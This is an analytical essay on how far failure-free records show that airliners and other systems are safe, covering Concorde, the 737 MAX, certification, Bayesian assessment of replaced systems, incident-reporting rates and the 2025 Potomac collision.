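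Even the airlines of a whole region may make too few flights for a record without fatal accidents to be good evidence that they are safer than average. IATA's accident counts and rates imply that airlines from the Middle East and North Africa made about 1.9 million flights in 2025. At that pace, they would have made about 13 million since the start of 2019. If their true fatal accident rate were the world average, they would have had a 10% chance of completing those flights without a fatal accident. A clean record over that many flights is some evidence that they are safer than average, but not enough to meet the usual standard.

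The world average is too easy a comparison for modern jets, because it includes turboprops and older aircraft. To show that it matches Airbus' rate for fourth-generation jets, a new type would need about 75 million flights without a fatal accident.

As flying gets safer, a fleet also needs more flights without a fatal accident to show that it is as safe as average. Boeing calculates that the fatal accident rate fell by 60% between the last two decades, while the number of flights rose by 22%. The number of flights needed therefore grew to two and a half times what it had been, much faster than the number of flights flown. As a result, more fleets have no fatal accidents, and such a record is weaker evidence that a fleet is safer than average.

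### Choosing the slice after seeing the results

Suppose that 50 airlines each make a million flights and all have the average fatal accident rate. Each has an 84% chance of having no fatal accident, so about 42 of them will have clean records. Choosing one of those airlines would not make a passenger any safer, because the others have the same accident rate.

Larger slices don't remove the problem. An average airline that makes 17 million flights has a 5% chance of a clean record, but there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 such airlines will have one. Someone who picks out a clean airline from the 20 and then applies the rule of three will claim 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as average, even though all 20 are equally safe and its clean record is due to luck.

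One remedy is to require a longer record when examining more slices. With 20 slices, keeping the overall chance of such a mistake to about 5% takes roughly 34 million clean flights instead of 17 million. Another is to choose a slice from its past record and judge it only on later flights, which played no part in the choice.

The choice of what to count matters as much as the choice of which part of the record to examine. Boeing's figures for Western and Central Africa show no fatal jet accidents in 2016–2025, but airlines there lost six aircraft, and their hull-loss rate was about eight times that of the next worst region. They made only about half a million jet flights. The chance of no fatal accidents in that many flights would be 91% at the world average rate, and about 40% even at ten times that rate.

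The choice of start date can also produce a clean record. IATA reports no deaths on board North Asian airlines since 2023. Starting the count in 2022 would include the China Eastern crash, because the region includes China. The record since 2023 covers roughly 19 million flights, just enough to pass the 17-million test, but the test assumes that nobody chose the period because it had no deaths.

Accident totals are published annually, but a very safe year can occur by chance. In 2017, seven of about four billion airline passengers died in accidents. In *Airline Safety*, Barnett (2018) asked whether this meant that the old differences between countries had nearly disappeared, and warned against assuming so. The gap between the tiers in 2018–2022 supports his caution. Airbus' *Aviation safety trends show need for continued vigilance* (2025) reports no fatal jet accidents in 2023 and four in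 2024. With an average of about three a year, as in Boeing's figures for the last decade, there is a 37% chance that at least one of ten years will have none, so both years could have occurred without any change in safety.

The same mistake appears in lists of the "safest" aircraft types. Thomas (2024), in *What Are The World's Safest Aircraft?*, based his list on Boeing's table and included types with fewer than a million flights. He also discounted two fatal accidents in which A320neo family aircraft hit ground vehicles, which changed the definition of a failure after he had seen which aircraft had one. The 787 and the CRJ-700, two types in the "zero club" of aircraft with no fatal hull loss, had fatal crashes in 2025, according to Voronoi's *Accident Rate by Aircraft Type*. The later crash happened seven months after Thomas published his list.

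A failure-free part of a record is better evidence if someone had a reason to expect it in advance. Fourth-generation jets have computers that stop pilots from taking the aircraft outside safe limits, which should prevent losses of control in flight. Airbus' *Accident Rates* reports that in the last decade these jets had no fatal accidents caused by loss of control in flight. Airbus cites 293 million flights as a strong statistical basis, but that total goes back to 1988. These jets made about 21 million flights in 2025, so even if every year of the last decade had been as busy, the total for the decade would be at most 210 million. The upper bound on the rate of these accidents is then no lower than one per 70 million flights, which is still impressive. The prediction also followed from how the system works, so nobody had to search the accident categories for one with a zero.

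### Concorde

The supersonic airliner Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003 and had no fatal crash in its first 24 years of service. On 25 July 2000, an Air France Concorde crashed just after take-off from Paris, killing all 109 people on board and four on the ground.

Concorde had one disaster in 27 years of service, which Downer points out would be an extraordinary achievement for most airliners. But only 14 Concordes entered service, and they flew far less often than other jets. He puts their total at about 50,000 flights, compared with 232 million by the Boeing 737 over the same period.

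Both figures look wrong, though not by enough to affect his argument. Boeing's table gives no separate flight count for Concorde. After 20 years of service, however, the aviation journalist Doyle reported that British Airways' most-used Concorde had made 6,800 flights and its least-used just under 4,000, with each adding 300 to 350 a year. For the Air France aircraft that crashed, Doyle, Kingsley-Jones and colleagues gave 3,978 flights, while Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Aérospatiale / BAC Concorde 101 F-BTSC, Tuesday 25 July 2000* gives 4,873. If the rest of the Air France fleet was similar, all the Concordes together had probably made between 55,000 and 85,000 flights by the day of the crash.

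Boeing's hull-loss counts and rates imply that by the end of 2025 the earliest 737 models had made about 58 million flights, the next series 77 million and the third series 140 million. Most of the third series' flights came after Concorde retired, so the 737s of Concorde's era probably made fewer than 150 million flights, which is still over a thousand times as many as Concorde made.

The table shows how likely Concorde's clean record was at different fatal accident rates, first with Downer's total and then with 80,000 flights.

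| Concorde's true fatal accident rate | Chance of no fatal accident in 50,000 flights | Chance in 80,000 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Today's average (1 in 5.6 million) | 99% | 99% |
| 10 times today's average | 91% | 87% |
| 100 times today's average | 41% | 24% |

Before its fatal crash on 25 July 2000, Concorde had made 50,000 flights without a fatal accident. That record was only 2.4 times as likely for an aircraft as safe as today's average as for one a hundred times as dangerous. The 95% upper bound on Concorde's fatal accident rate was one in about 17,000 flights. Anyone who called it one of the safest airliners in the world was relying on a record that a very dangerous aircraft could easily have had.

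The crash gave Concorde a rate of one fatal accident in 50,000 flights, or 20 per million, far above the 3 per million in the worst row of Boeing's table. Downer concludes that Concorde was an order of magnitude less reliable than conventional airliners. This is a reasonable best estimate, but one crash is a small sample. An aircraft with the second-generation rate of 1.11 per million had about a 5% chance of at least one fatal accident in 50,000 flights, or 8% in 80,000. The crash is therefore fairly strong evidence that Concorde was less reliable than its contemporaries, but how much less is very uncertain.

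Failures that had not killed anyone provided more useful evidence. Tyrepress' *Concorde "Had History Of Tyre Failures"*, summarising the French investigators' findings, counts 57 incidents of tyres bursting on the runway since 1976. Burst tyres had damaged the fuel tanks six times before the crash. BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, later acknowledged that the destruction of a tyre was "not an improbable event on Concorde" but said that it had never before caused a fuel fire.

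As with the automatic landings in crosswinds, the relevant exposure was only a small part of the record of 50,000 flights, namely the bursts, or more narrowly the six damaged tanks. Six cases without a fire could easily happen even if each damaged tank had a one-in-three chance of catching fire. The probability would be about 9%.

### What a larger fleet adds

The CRJ-700 series of regional jets had a much stronger clean record. Boeing's figures imply that these jets had made about 22 million flights before their first fatal hull loss, in January 2025, when one collided with an army helicopter near Washington. If they had been no safer than the average third-generation jet, they would have had only about a 5% chance of making that many flights without a fatal hull loss.

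The table compares this record with those of Concorde and the 737-600 to -900 series, which has had 11 fatal hull losses. For a type that has crashed, the upper bound is the crash rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing so few crashes. With 11 crashes, the bound is about 18/n, compared with 3/n for none.

| Aircraft | Flights | Fatal hull losses | Upper bound at 95% confidence, per million flights |
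|---|---|---|---|
| Concorde, before July 2000 | 50,000 | 0 | 60 |
| CRJ-700 series, before January 2025 | about 22 million | 0 | 0.14 |
| 737-600 to -900, to the end of 2025 | about 140 million | 11 | 0.13 |

The 737 series has had 11 fatal hull losses, yet its record is slightly stronger statistical evidence of safety than the CRJ-700 series' record with none, and far stronger than Concorde's ever was. Those losses also allow a direct estimate of its fatal hull-loss rate, about 0.08 per million flights.

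A new type has no such record, so an assessor has to start from experience with other aircraft. Suppose an assessor had expected Concorde to have the second-generation rate of about one fatal accident in 900,000 flights, and had given this expectation the same weight as 900,000 flights of experience. After 50,000 flights without a fatal accident, the estimate would have improved only to about one in 950,000. Almost all of the estimate would still have come from treating Concorde as an ordinary airliner, which was hard to justify because its speed required a new wing shape, unusual landing gear, heat-resistant alloys and a much higher cruising altitude.

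## Why an old record can speak for a new aircraft: stable designs and changed ones

Most new jets resemble their predecessors much more closely than Concorde did. Downer, who studies science and technology at the University of Bristol, thinks this resemblance is the main reason anyone can predict how reliable a new jet will be.

### Downer's puzzle

Regulators have to decide whether a new jetliner is safe before it carries passengers. They want its critical systems to fail no more than about once in a billion hours, and test flights cover only a tiny fraction of that time. Manufacturers therefore also rely on laboratory tests and mathematical models. Downer argues that these cannot show that the failure rate is that low, because nobody can know that they reproduce everything that matters in service.

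The difficulty grows with the reliability claimed. To support a claim of one failure in 10,000 hours, tests and models have to cover every circumstance that could cause failures about that often. For one in 100,000 hours, they also have to cover circumstances ten times as rare, such as an obscure combination of inputs that crashes a program. Downer calls this progression the "march of nines" in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, because each step adds a nine to a figure like 99.99%. Long before engineers reach a claim of one failure in a billion hours, it depends on events that nobody has seen or thought of, and they can't know whether their list of hazards to test is complete.

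Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that, by this reasoning, the reliability we expect of jetliners should be impossible to achieve. Yet jetliners seem to achieve it. He infers from accident rates that their critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours.

A rough calculation supports him. Boeing attributes five fatal jet accidents in 2016–2025 mainly to system or component failures. If jets made about 250 million flights in that decade and an average flight lasted two hours, there was one such accident per 100 million hours. If each jet has 100 critical systems, each system caused a fatal accident about once in 10 billion hours. This leaves out critical failures that everyone survived and any design faults behind accidents in other categories, but the result would have to be wrong by a factor of ten to resolve the puzzle.

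### Downer's answer

Downer thinks regulators' confidence in a new aircraft comes from the record of earlier ones. Airlines fly a type for millions of hours, in conditions no test programme would have included. When something fails or nearly fails, investigators look for the cause, and engineers correct it in that type and in later ones. The next type keeps most of the old design, so most of what the engineers learned still applies, and regulators can expect the new type to perform about as well as the last one. Officially, their confidence rests on tests and calculations. Downer thinks these are essential but could not justify so much confidence without the earlier record.

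He calls the industry's reluctance to depart from proven designs *design stability*. This reluctance is expensive because manufacturers have to delay or give up new materials and technologies that could give them an advantage over their competitors.

Jets became so reliable because the industry learned from failures, but predicting their reliability requires only service experience and a stable design. If manufacturers kept building the same aircraft and nobody corrected anything, the failure rate would stay roughly the same, so the old record would predict it well even if the rate was high. An industry that corrected every fault but designed each aircraft from scratch might build excellent aircraft, but it would have no record from which to predict their reliability.

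### Too few reactors, too many designs

Downer doubts that other industries can copy this. Nuclear reactors have to be extremely reliable, but they are too few and too varied in design to accumulate a comparable record.

About 440 power reactors operate worldwide, so the industry gains about 440 reactor-years of experience a year. Suppose a designer claims that a reactor core will melt no more than once in a million years. By the rule of three, supporting this claim from experience alone would take 3 million reactor-years without a meltdown, or about 6,800 years at the present pace, even if all reactors were similar enough to share one record. Jets also fly far more hours in a year than reactors run. If the 33.1 million jet flights that Boeing counted in 2025 lasted two hours on average, jets flew about 66 million hours, while all the reactors together run about 4 million hours a year.

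Downer concludes that understanding why jetliners don't crash should make us doubt the safety of other supposedly ultra-reliable technologies. This argument is strong against precise claims about a whole reactor, where earthquakes, floods and operators' decisions matter, but weaker against claims about a simple shutdown program, because engineers can test it on hundreds of thousands of demands.

### Were jetliners really so stable?

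Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi, who studied the development of the Boeing 787, argue that airliners have changed more than Downer allows. About half of the 787's structure by weight is composite material, mostly carbon fibre set in plastic, whereas earlier jets used mainly aluminium. Fly-by-wire controls, which send the pilot's commands through computers, were also an innovation. If manufacturers introduced both without a wave of accidents, perhaps tests and models can establish more than Downer thinks.

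Downer replies that both technologies had already served in military aircraft. Armed forces accept a much higher risk of losing an aircraft, so they could discover problems that would have been intolerable in an airliner. On this view, civil manufacturers relied on the record from military service.

Engineers could learn about unexpected problems from military service, but that service alone can't have shown that the new technologies were reliable enough for airliners. A fleet of 2,000 fighters that each fly 250 hours a year accumulates 10 million hours in 20 years. Even with no relevant failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3 per 10 million hours, which is 300 times the rate allowed for airliners. Fighters also fly fewer hours than airliners, in different conditions and with different maintenance. The rest of the confidence must have come from tests, analysis and cautious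 introduction.

The dispute also exposes a weakness in the idea of design stability. If people call an innovation stable whenever it succeeds and radical whenever it fails, the idea fits every outcome and so can't predict any. It is useful only if people can judge in advance how large a change is. Downer acknowledges that regulators have never managed to define a "light modification" perfectly.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

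Boeing presented the 737 MAX as a new version of the 737, which had been in service since the 1960s and had already been revised twice. The MAX had larger, more efficient engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher. This made the nose rise too easily in some steep manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

A sensor on each side of the nose measures the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. If this angle was too steep, MCAS, a system most pilots did not know existed, adjusted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It used only one of the two sensors at a time and could act repeatedly if the reading stayed high. On earlier 737s, a faulty sensor could cause false warnings but did not make the aircraft repeatedly push its nose down.

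The MAX entered service in May 2017. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed soon after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board. Regulators then grounded the MAX worldwide. In both crashes, a false sensor reading had triggered MCAS repeatedly.

The first 737 MAX crash came after 17 months of service. If an average of 100 aircraft flew three or four times a day over that period, they had made roughly 150,000 to 200,000 flights. Older 737s had made well over 100 million, but none of those flights had exposed MCAS to a faulty sensor.

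Soon after the first crash, the FAA, the American aviation regulator, estimated that if Boeing did not fix the software, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. If each aircraft made 40,000 flights, that would be one crash per 13 million flights, which by itself would have roughly doubled the fatal hull-loss rate of the previous 737 series. A fault that dangerous would still have had a 98% chance of causing no crash in the first 200,000 flights, so a crash-free start would have been almost no evidence that the fault was absent.

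The estimate was probably far too low. The second crash came after perhaps another 130,000 flights. If the true rate had been one crash per 13 million flights, the chance of a crash that soon would have been about 1%.

The MAX shows that a small change to a familiar aircraft can make its predecessors' record misleading. The MAX is weaker evidence for Downer's claim about the limits of tests, because engineers know that sensors fail and could have foreseen this case. Downer himself attributes the crashes to avoidable design shortcomings. He reserves the term "rational accidents" for failures caused by reasonable but mistaken beliefs that even careful experts would have held.

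An old record applies to a new aircraft only if the factory still builds the design properly. Downer is also worried by the panel that blew out of a MAX 9 over Oregon in January 2024, apparently because someone had left out its bolts. He sees such an ordinary mistake as a sign that Boeing had become less willing to make the expensive choices its reliability depended on, though he warns against drawing large conclusions from a few events.

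### Who judges the size of a change?

The FAA examines new designs more closely than modifications, so someone has to decide which parts of an aircraft are really new. Downer (2009), in *Watching the Watchmaker*, describes how the FAA delegates much of its technical assessment to the manufacturers' own engineers. These designees usually have 15 to 20 years' experience and work on the aircraft they assess. The FAA relies on them partly to save money, but mainly because its own staff lack their close knowledge of the technology. In Downer's view, the FAA therefore judges the trustworthiness of an aircraft's builders more than the aircraft itself.

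Between 1980 and 1992, the number of designees per member of the FAA's certification staff rose from about 3 to 11. The FAA's review of its work on the Boeing 747-400 found that it delegated most for advanced computer systems, where designees handled an estimated 75% to 95% of test plans, and least for more familiar subjects such as aircraft structures. These figures are old, but they show a problem with relying on design stability. The regulator's own staff know less about newer systems, so they depend more on the manufacturer to tell them whether the old record still applies.

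### The same machine in new conditions

The American rifles in Vietnam show that a record can lose its value even if nobody changes the design. A formula that Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) use in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* helps to explain why. Divide the demands on a system into types. Let tᵢ be the proportion of demands of type i, and qᵢ the chance of failure on a demand of that type. The overall chance of failure is then

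t₁q₁ + t₂q₂ + … + tₙqₙ.

A move to a wetter climate changes the proportions of rifle use in dry and humid conditions. If the army had recorded separately how its rifles performed in each, it could have corrected its estimate by putting the new proportions into the formula. A change in discipline is harder to allow for. If soldiers clean their rifles less often, the chance of failure rises within each type of condition, and the army can't calculate the increase by reweighting the old data.

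Detailed logs make the first kind of correction possible. Salako and Muhammad describe logs for driverless cars that store the software version and driving conditions with every decision a safety monitor makes. An assessor can then select the part of the record that matches the new conditions.

Another approach is to make the old conditions deliberately harsh. If the tests include more of the demands on which the system is most likely to fail, but leave each type of demand as it would be in real use, the overall failure rate in service should be no higher than in the tests. Salako and colleagues point out that this argument can still go wrong, for example if engineers have misjudged which demands are difficult.

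Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a driverless car that moves from winter to summer driving. They suppose that 14% of winter scenarios are adverse but only 9% of summer ones, and treat this as grounds for 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. The comparison depends on how well the list of adverse scenarios covers the real dangers. If the list includes ice and darkness but omits the extra cyclists in summer, the confidence is misplaced.

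### How a small doubt limits what carries over

Under IEC 61508, past use counts as evidence only if the earlier system and its conditions of use were identical to the new ones. Salako and colleagues consider this too strict, because small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability. Other rules allow some change. American regulators can approve a new medical device through a simplified process if it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and French railway law requires that changes leave safety at least as good as before.

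Neither approach gives a number for how much of the old record to count. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) try to supply one in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. They apply conservative Bayesian inference to the case of an assessor who knows something about an old system and has a stated confidence that its replacement is no worse.

Suppose that the old system is known to fail once in 1,000 demands, and the assessor is 90% sure that the new one is no worse. In the least favourable case, the new system has a 90% chance of being exactly as good as the old one and a 10% chance of failing every time. Its expected chance of failure is

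0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1009,

or about 1 in 10. If the old system had failed only once in a billion demands, the answer would still be about 1 in 10. The assessor has not said how bad the new system could be if it is worse, so the doubt about the change outweighs everything known about the old system.

Testing the new system reduces this problem quickly, because a system that fails very often would soon fail during testing. The table shows the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand, assuming the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands.

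| Clean demands on the new system | 90% sure that it is no worse | 99% sure that it is no worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 9 | 1 in 48 |
| 10 | 1 in 195 | 1 in 585 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 960 | 1 in 990 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

However long the new system runs without failing, its worst-case chance of failure never falls below 1 in 1,000. This is because the assessor has claimed nothing better than 1 in 1,000 for the old system and has said only that the new one is no worse, so the two could be equally good. The limit disappears if the assessor also claims some chance that the old system was fault-free. If that chance is 50% and the assessor is 90% sure that the new system is no worse, the worst-case chance of failure after 10,000 demands without a failure falls to about 1 in 27,000.

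### What this means at a billion hours

We can apply the same reasoning to a system that runs continuously. Let δ be a small probability that a new version is worse than the old one, and let λ be its failure rate if so. After t clean hours, the possibility of a worse version adds about

δλe^(−λt)

to the expected failure rate. If λ is very high, the new version would already have failed, and if λ is very low, it does little harm. The expression is greatest when λ = 1/t, where it equals δ/(et), or about 0.37δ/t.

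Bringing this added risk down to one failure per billion hours takes 3.7 million clean hours if δ is 1%, and 37 million if δ is 10%. An assessor who starts with no view needs a billion clean hours to reach the same expected failure rate. A good old record can therefore save a lot of time if the old system was reliable enough and the change was very unlikely to have made it worse. But a fleet of 300 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would still need about four years to fly 3.7 million hours, and passengers would bear the risk in the meantime. The MAX fleet had probably flown fewer than half a million hours when the first one crashed.

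### What "no worse" has to mean

The value of the old record thus depends heavily on δ, and engineers can have quite different reasons for thinking it small.

A company that adopts better methods should build more reliable products on average, but a particular new product may still be less reliable than an old one that turned out unusually well. If the company has only corrected known faults, the comparison is more direct, but corrections sometimes introduce new faults. Salako and colleagues suggest estimating the probability that a correction has made the product worse from how often similar corrections have done so. By the formula (n + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of past changes, all successful, someone who starts with no view would need to see 98 successful changes out of 98 to be 99% sure that the next one will succeed.

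The strongest reason for relying on an old record is that the new system fails only in situations where the old one also failed. This should hold if engineers add an independent safety monitor and leave everything else alone. The new system is then no worse than the old one, whatever the old one's failure rate was. But the addition must not create new ways to fail, as MCAS did on the 737 MAX. The MAX could crash after a false sensor reading that earlier 737s could survive.

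A new component can also meet its specification better than the old one did and still make the whole system worse. Littlewood and colleagues explain that this can happen if the specification misdescribes what the rest of the system needs, because the component then reliably does the wrong thing. They use the same mathematics for a change of environment, such as Ariane 5's new flight path.

### Why an improvement can make a clean record weaker evidence

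Even an assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one cannot directly apply their beliefs about the old system to the new one. Littlewood and colleagues prove that doing so, though it may seem cautious, can be too optimistic once the new system has passed some tests.

Suppose, for example, that an assessor thinks an old system is equally likely to fail 1 time in 10 or 1 time in 100,000, and applies the same beliefs to its replacement. The replacement then handles 100 demands without failing. A system that fails 1 time in 10 would almost never do this, so the assessor is nearly certain that the replacement has the lower failure rate, and expects it to fail about once in 79,000 demands.

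But perhaps the engineers improved the bad version without making it good. Suppose that the replacement fails 1 time in 100 if the old system was bad, and 1 time in 100,000 if it was good. The replacement is no worse than the old system in either case. But the improvement can make a fault rare enough to be missed in testing, since a system that fails 1 time in 100 has a 37% chance of handling 100 demands without failing. After 100 such demands, there is still a 27% chance that the replacement is this mediocre version, and the replacement's expected chance of failure is about 1 in 370.

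The effect is smaller in Littlewood and colleagues' own example, but it grows as the clean record gets longer. After 100,000 clean demands, an assessor who transfers the old beliefs expects one failure in about 112,000 demands. The worst case consistent with "no worse" is one in 38,000.

### When more old evidence stops helping

A very long record from the old system can also reduce confidence in the new one. Salako and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that moves from one city to another. The assessor is 90% sure that in each city the car causes no more than one fatal event in 10 billion miles, and 95% sure that the new city is no more dangerous than the old one. The assessor wants to be 95% sure that the rate in the new city is below one in 100 million miles, roughly the rate for human drivers in America. Their formula gives these worst-case results.

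| Clean miles in the old city | Confidence before driving in the new city | Clean miles needed in the new city |
|---|---|---|
| Old record ignored | 90% | 75.5 million |
| 75.5 million | 92% | 51 million |
| 460 million | 94% | 17 million |
| 7.55 billion | 89% | 87 million |
| 50 billion | 10% | 516 million |

At first the old record reduces the miles needed in the new city by more than three quarters. But a car that causes one fatal event in 10 billion miles has less than a 1% chance of driving 50 billion without one, so a record that long suggests that the car is almost perfect in the old city. The assessor was 95% sure overall that the new city was no more dangerous, but did not say whether this would hold if the car proved almost perfect in the old one. In the worst case, the remaining 5% of doubt falls entirely on the possibility that the car is almost perfect in the old city but just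 misses the target in the new one.

Salako and colleagues expect readers to find this belief unreasonable. They recommend that assessors look for knowledge that contradicts it and add that knowledge to their stated beliefs. For example, an assessor may have grounds to be equally confident about the new city whether the car was excellent or mediocre in the old one. If the assessor states this for a few broad ranges of performance, the old record stays useful for longer in the worst cases they calculate, but confidence still falls eventually.

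## Incident reports: whether a failure would have been noticed

The bounds in the earlier sections assume that every failure was recorded. If some weren't, the record may be clean only because nobody noticed them. The *detection probability*, d, is the chance that someone would notice and record a failure if it occurred.

### The corrected bound

Suppose that failures occur independently at a rate of λ per flight over T flights. The expected number of failures is λT, and the expected number in the record is λdT. The chance that the record contains none is therefore

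e^(−λdT).

This falls to 5% when λdT is about 3, so the upper bound at 95% confidence becomes

3/(dT).

If d is 1, this is the ordinary rule of three, and a million flights without a recorded failure give a bound of 3 failures per million. If d is 0.05, the bound is 60 per million, the same as 50,000 fully observed flights without a failure would give.

An assessor rarely knows d. *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment* (Ammann, Brilliant and Knight, 1992) studies software tests in which some failures may go unobserved, and finds that the usual calculation makes assessors overconfident. Imperfect detection need not prevent a very low bound on the failure rate, but it can limit how much confidence the bound deserves. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the testers' checks cannot detect a fault at all. Even a program that fails constantly then has at least a 10% chance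 of a clean record, however long the test lasts. No amount of testing can then give a 95% bound, which would need a failure rate at which a clean record had only a 5% chance.

### Crashes and lesser faults

When an airliner crashes, d is close to 1. People notice that the aircraft has not arrived, and US law requires the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to investigate every civil aviation accident, so reporting doesn't depend on someone deciding that the crash is worth mentioning.

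A lesser fault enters the record only if someone notices it, recognises it as a fault and reports it, and someone else then classifies the report correctly. If each of these four steps happens half the time, independently of the others, the chance that the fault enters the record (d) is about 6%.

Sometimes the people involved in a failure have no way to notice it. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) quotes a pilot who was landing at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport in April 2024 when the aircraft's collision-avoidance system gave an alert. The system showed what the pilot took to be a helicopter about 300 feet below. The pilot never saw it and air traffic control had not mentioned it, so without the alert the pilot would have had nothing to report.

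### How aviation raises the detection probability

On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for warning everyone else.

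The FAA responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which has collected voluntary reports since April 1976. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, NASA runs it because the FAA recognised that pilots would be reluctant to report to the agency that could punish them. NASA's analysts remove anything that could identify the reporter, and regulations bar the FAA from using the reports in enforcement.

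Reports can lead directly to changes. Clearfield and Tilcsik, who wrote a book on why complex systems fail, describe a crew who received a late runway change and could not descend fast enough to meet the required altitude. The crew filed a report, and the FAA changed the approach procedure.

Airlines and air traffic control have similar voluntary programmes, but controllers must report certain events, such as a suspected loss of the required distance between aircraft. Airlines also monitor data from aircraft recorders, which does not depend on anyone's willingness to report. A national programme called ASIAS combines these sources. It had more than 250 participants in 2024, including 45 airlines.

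Even automatic recording has gaps. The collision-avoidance system on airliners first gives a traffic advisory, a warning that another aircraft is close. If the danger grows, it gives a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. According to the NTSB, nearly all flights in the ASIAS programme record resolution advisories, but only about 42% record traffic advisories.

### What a count of reports can show

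ASRS generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. We can learn little from these counts about how dangerous flying is. The expected number of reports is λdT, so the count can double because events become twice as common per flight (λ), people report twice as large a share of them (d), or there are twice as many flights (T).

The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF), which runs a reporting programme for smaller operators, had this difficulty in 2025. Its monthly reports fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. A 30% drop in d would have produced this fall with no change in safety. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests that winter weather and holiday traffic had raised the January figure, that safety may have improved, and that members may have become less willing to report. ACSF's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* calls the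 fall over the whole year encouraging, though the foundation plans to watch for "reporting fatigue".

Reports also come disproportionately from some groups. Of the 8,846 that NASA received in February 2026, airline and air-taxi pilots sent 4,695, controllers 266 and mechanics 260. Hazards that only a mechanic would see may therefore be under-represented. Some events produce several reports, so the ACSF's 2,079 reports in 2025 concerned 1,458 events.

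People may also disagree about what to count. A common definition of a near midair collision is a pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. According to *Remote ID for separation provision and multi-agent navigation* (2023), these figures go back to an FAA study of about 4,500 near misses in 1968, which relied on pilots' estimates of distance. The FAA's current definition also includes any encounter that a crew reports as a collision hazard, so whether a pass counts can depend on the crew.

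### The collision near Washington

In 2018, Clearfield and Tilcsik wrote that nobody had died in a commercial airline accident in the United States since 2013. The collision near Washington in January 2025 was the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter was flying south along the Potomac River on Route 4, a charted helicopter route that passed Reagan National. It was on an evaluation flight with night vision goggles. American Airlines flight 5342, a CRJ700 regional jet operated by PSA Airlines, was approaching the airport from the south. The controller asked the jet's crew to land on runway 33 instead of runway 1, which took the jet across the helicopter's path.

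Route 4 had a maximum altitude of 200 feet near the airport. A helicopter at that height over the eastern shore would pass about 75 feet below a jet on the normal descent to runway 33, and the gap was smaller further out over the river. In practice, safety depended on the pilots seeing each other.

One controller was handling both helicopters and airliners, with 12 aircraft on frequency about 90 seconds before the collision. He told the helicopter crew about the jet, but because of poor reception they did not hear that it was "circling" to runway 33. The instructor on board said they had it in sight, while five airliners were approaching in the dark. About 20 seconds before impact, the controller asked whether they had the jet in sight and told them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the words "pass behind that". The instructor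 again said they had the jet in sight.

The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, killing all 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter. The jet's collision-avoidance system could not issue an instruction to climb because it does not give resolution advisories below 900 feet.

NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists several causes. The FAA had placed the helicopter route too close to the approach path, had not regularly reviewed it and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk. Controllers relied too heavily on pilots to keep apart by sight, and the helicopter crew failed to do so. The Army had not made sure its pilots knew how far off their altimeters could be, and as a result the crew flew too high.

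### What people had already recorded

The table shows how many close encounters between helicopters and other aircraft near the airport the NTSB found in different sources after the accident.

| Source | Period | Encounters counted | Number | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar, airliners | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | Within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | 15,214 | 4,700 |
| Radar, airliners | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | Within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically | 85 | 26 |
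| Radar, helicopters on Routes 1 and 4 | Jan 2018–Feb 2025, with gaps | Within 500 feet | 348 | 67 |
| Pilots' reports to airline programmes | Feb 2020–Oct 2024 | Close calls | 85 | 18 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | Mar 2013–Mar 2024 | Close calls | 90 | 8 |
| ASRS database | 1988–2024 | Close calls | 33 | 0.9 |
| Army near-miss database | Oct 2019–Feb 2025 | Near misses | 0 | 0 |

One count of 85 comes from radar and the other from pilots, and they match by coincidence. The radar counts for airliners cover 944,179 take-offs and landings. The NTSB gives the 85 radar encounters as 0.004% of these, but the correct figure is 0.009%.

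Comparing the sources gives a rough idea of d. If pilots should report every pass within 500 feet, the number of reports they made to their airlines is about a quarter of the number there should have been, and the number in the ASRS database is about 1%. These proportions are approximate because pilots also report wider passes and NASA publishes only some of the reports it receives.

By one measure, flights near Reagan National even looked safer than average, with 13.9 resolution advisories per 10,000 flights compared with 21.7 nationally. But the collision-avoidance system does not give these advisories at low altitude, so the measure left out encounters close to the runway, where this collision happened.

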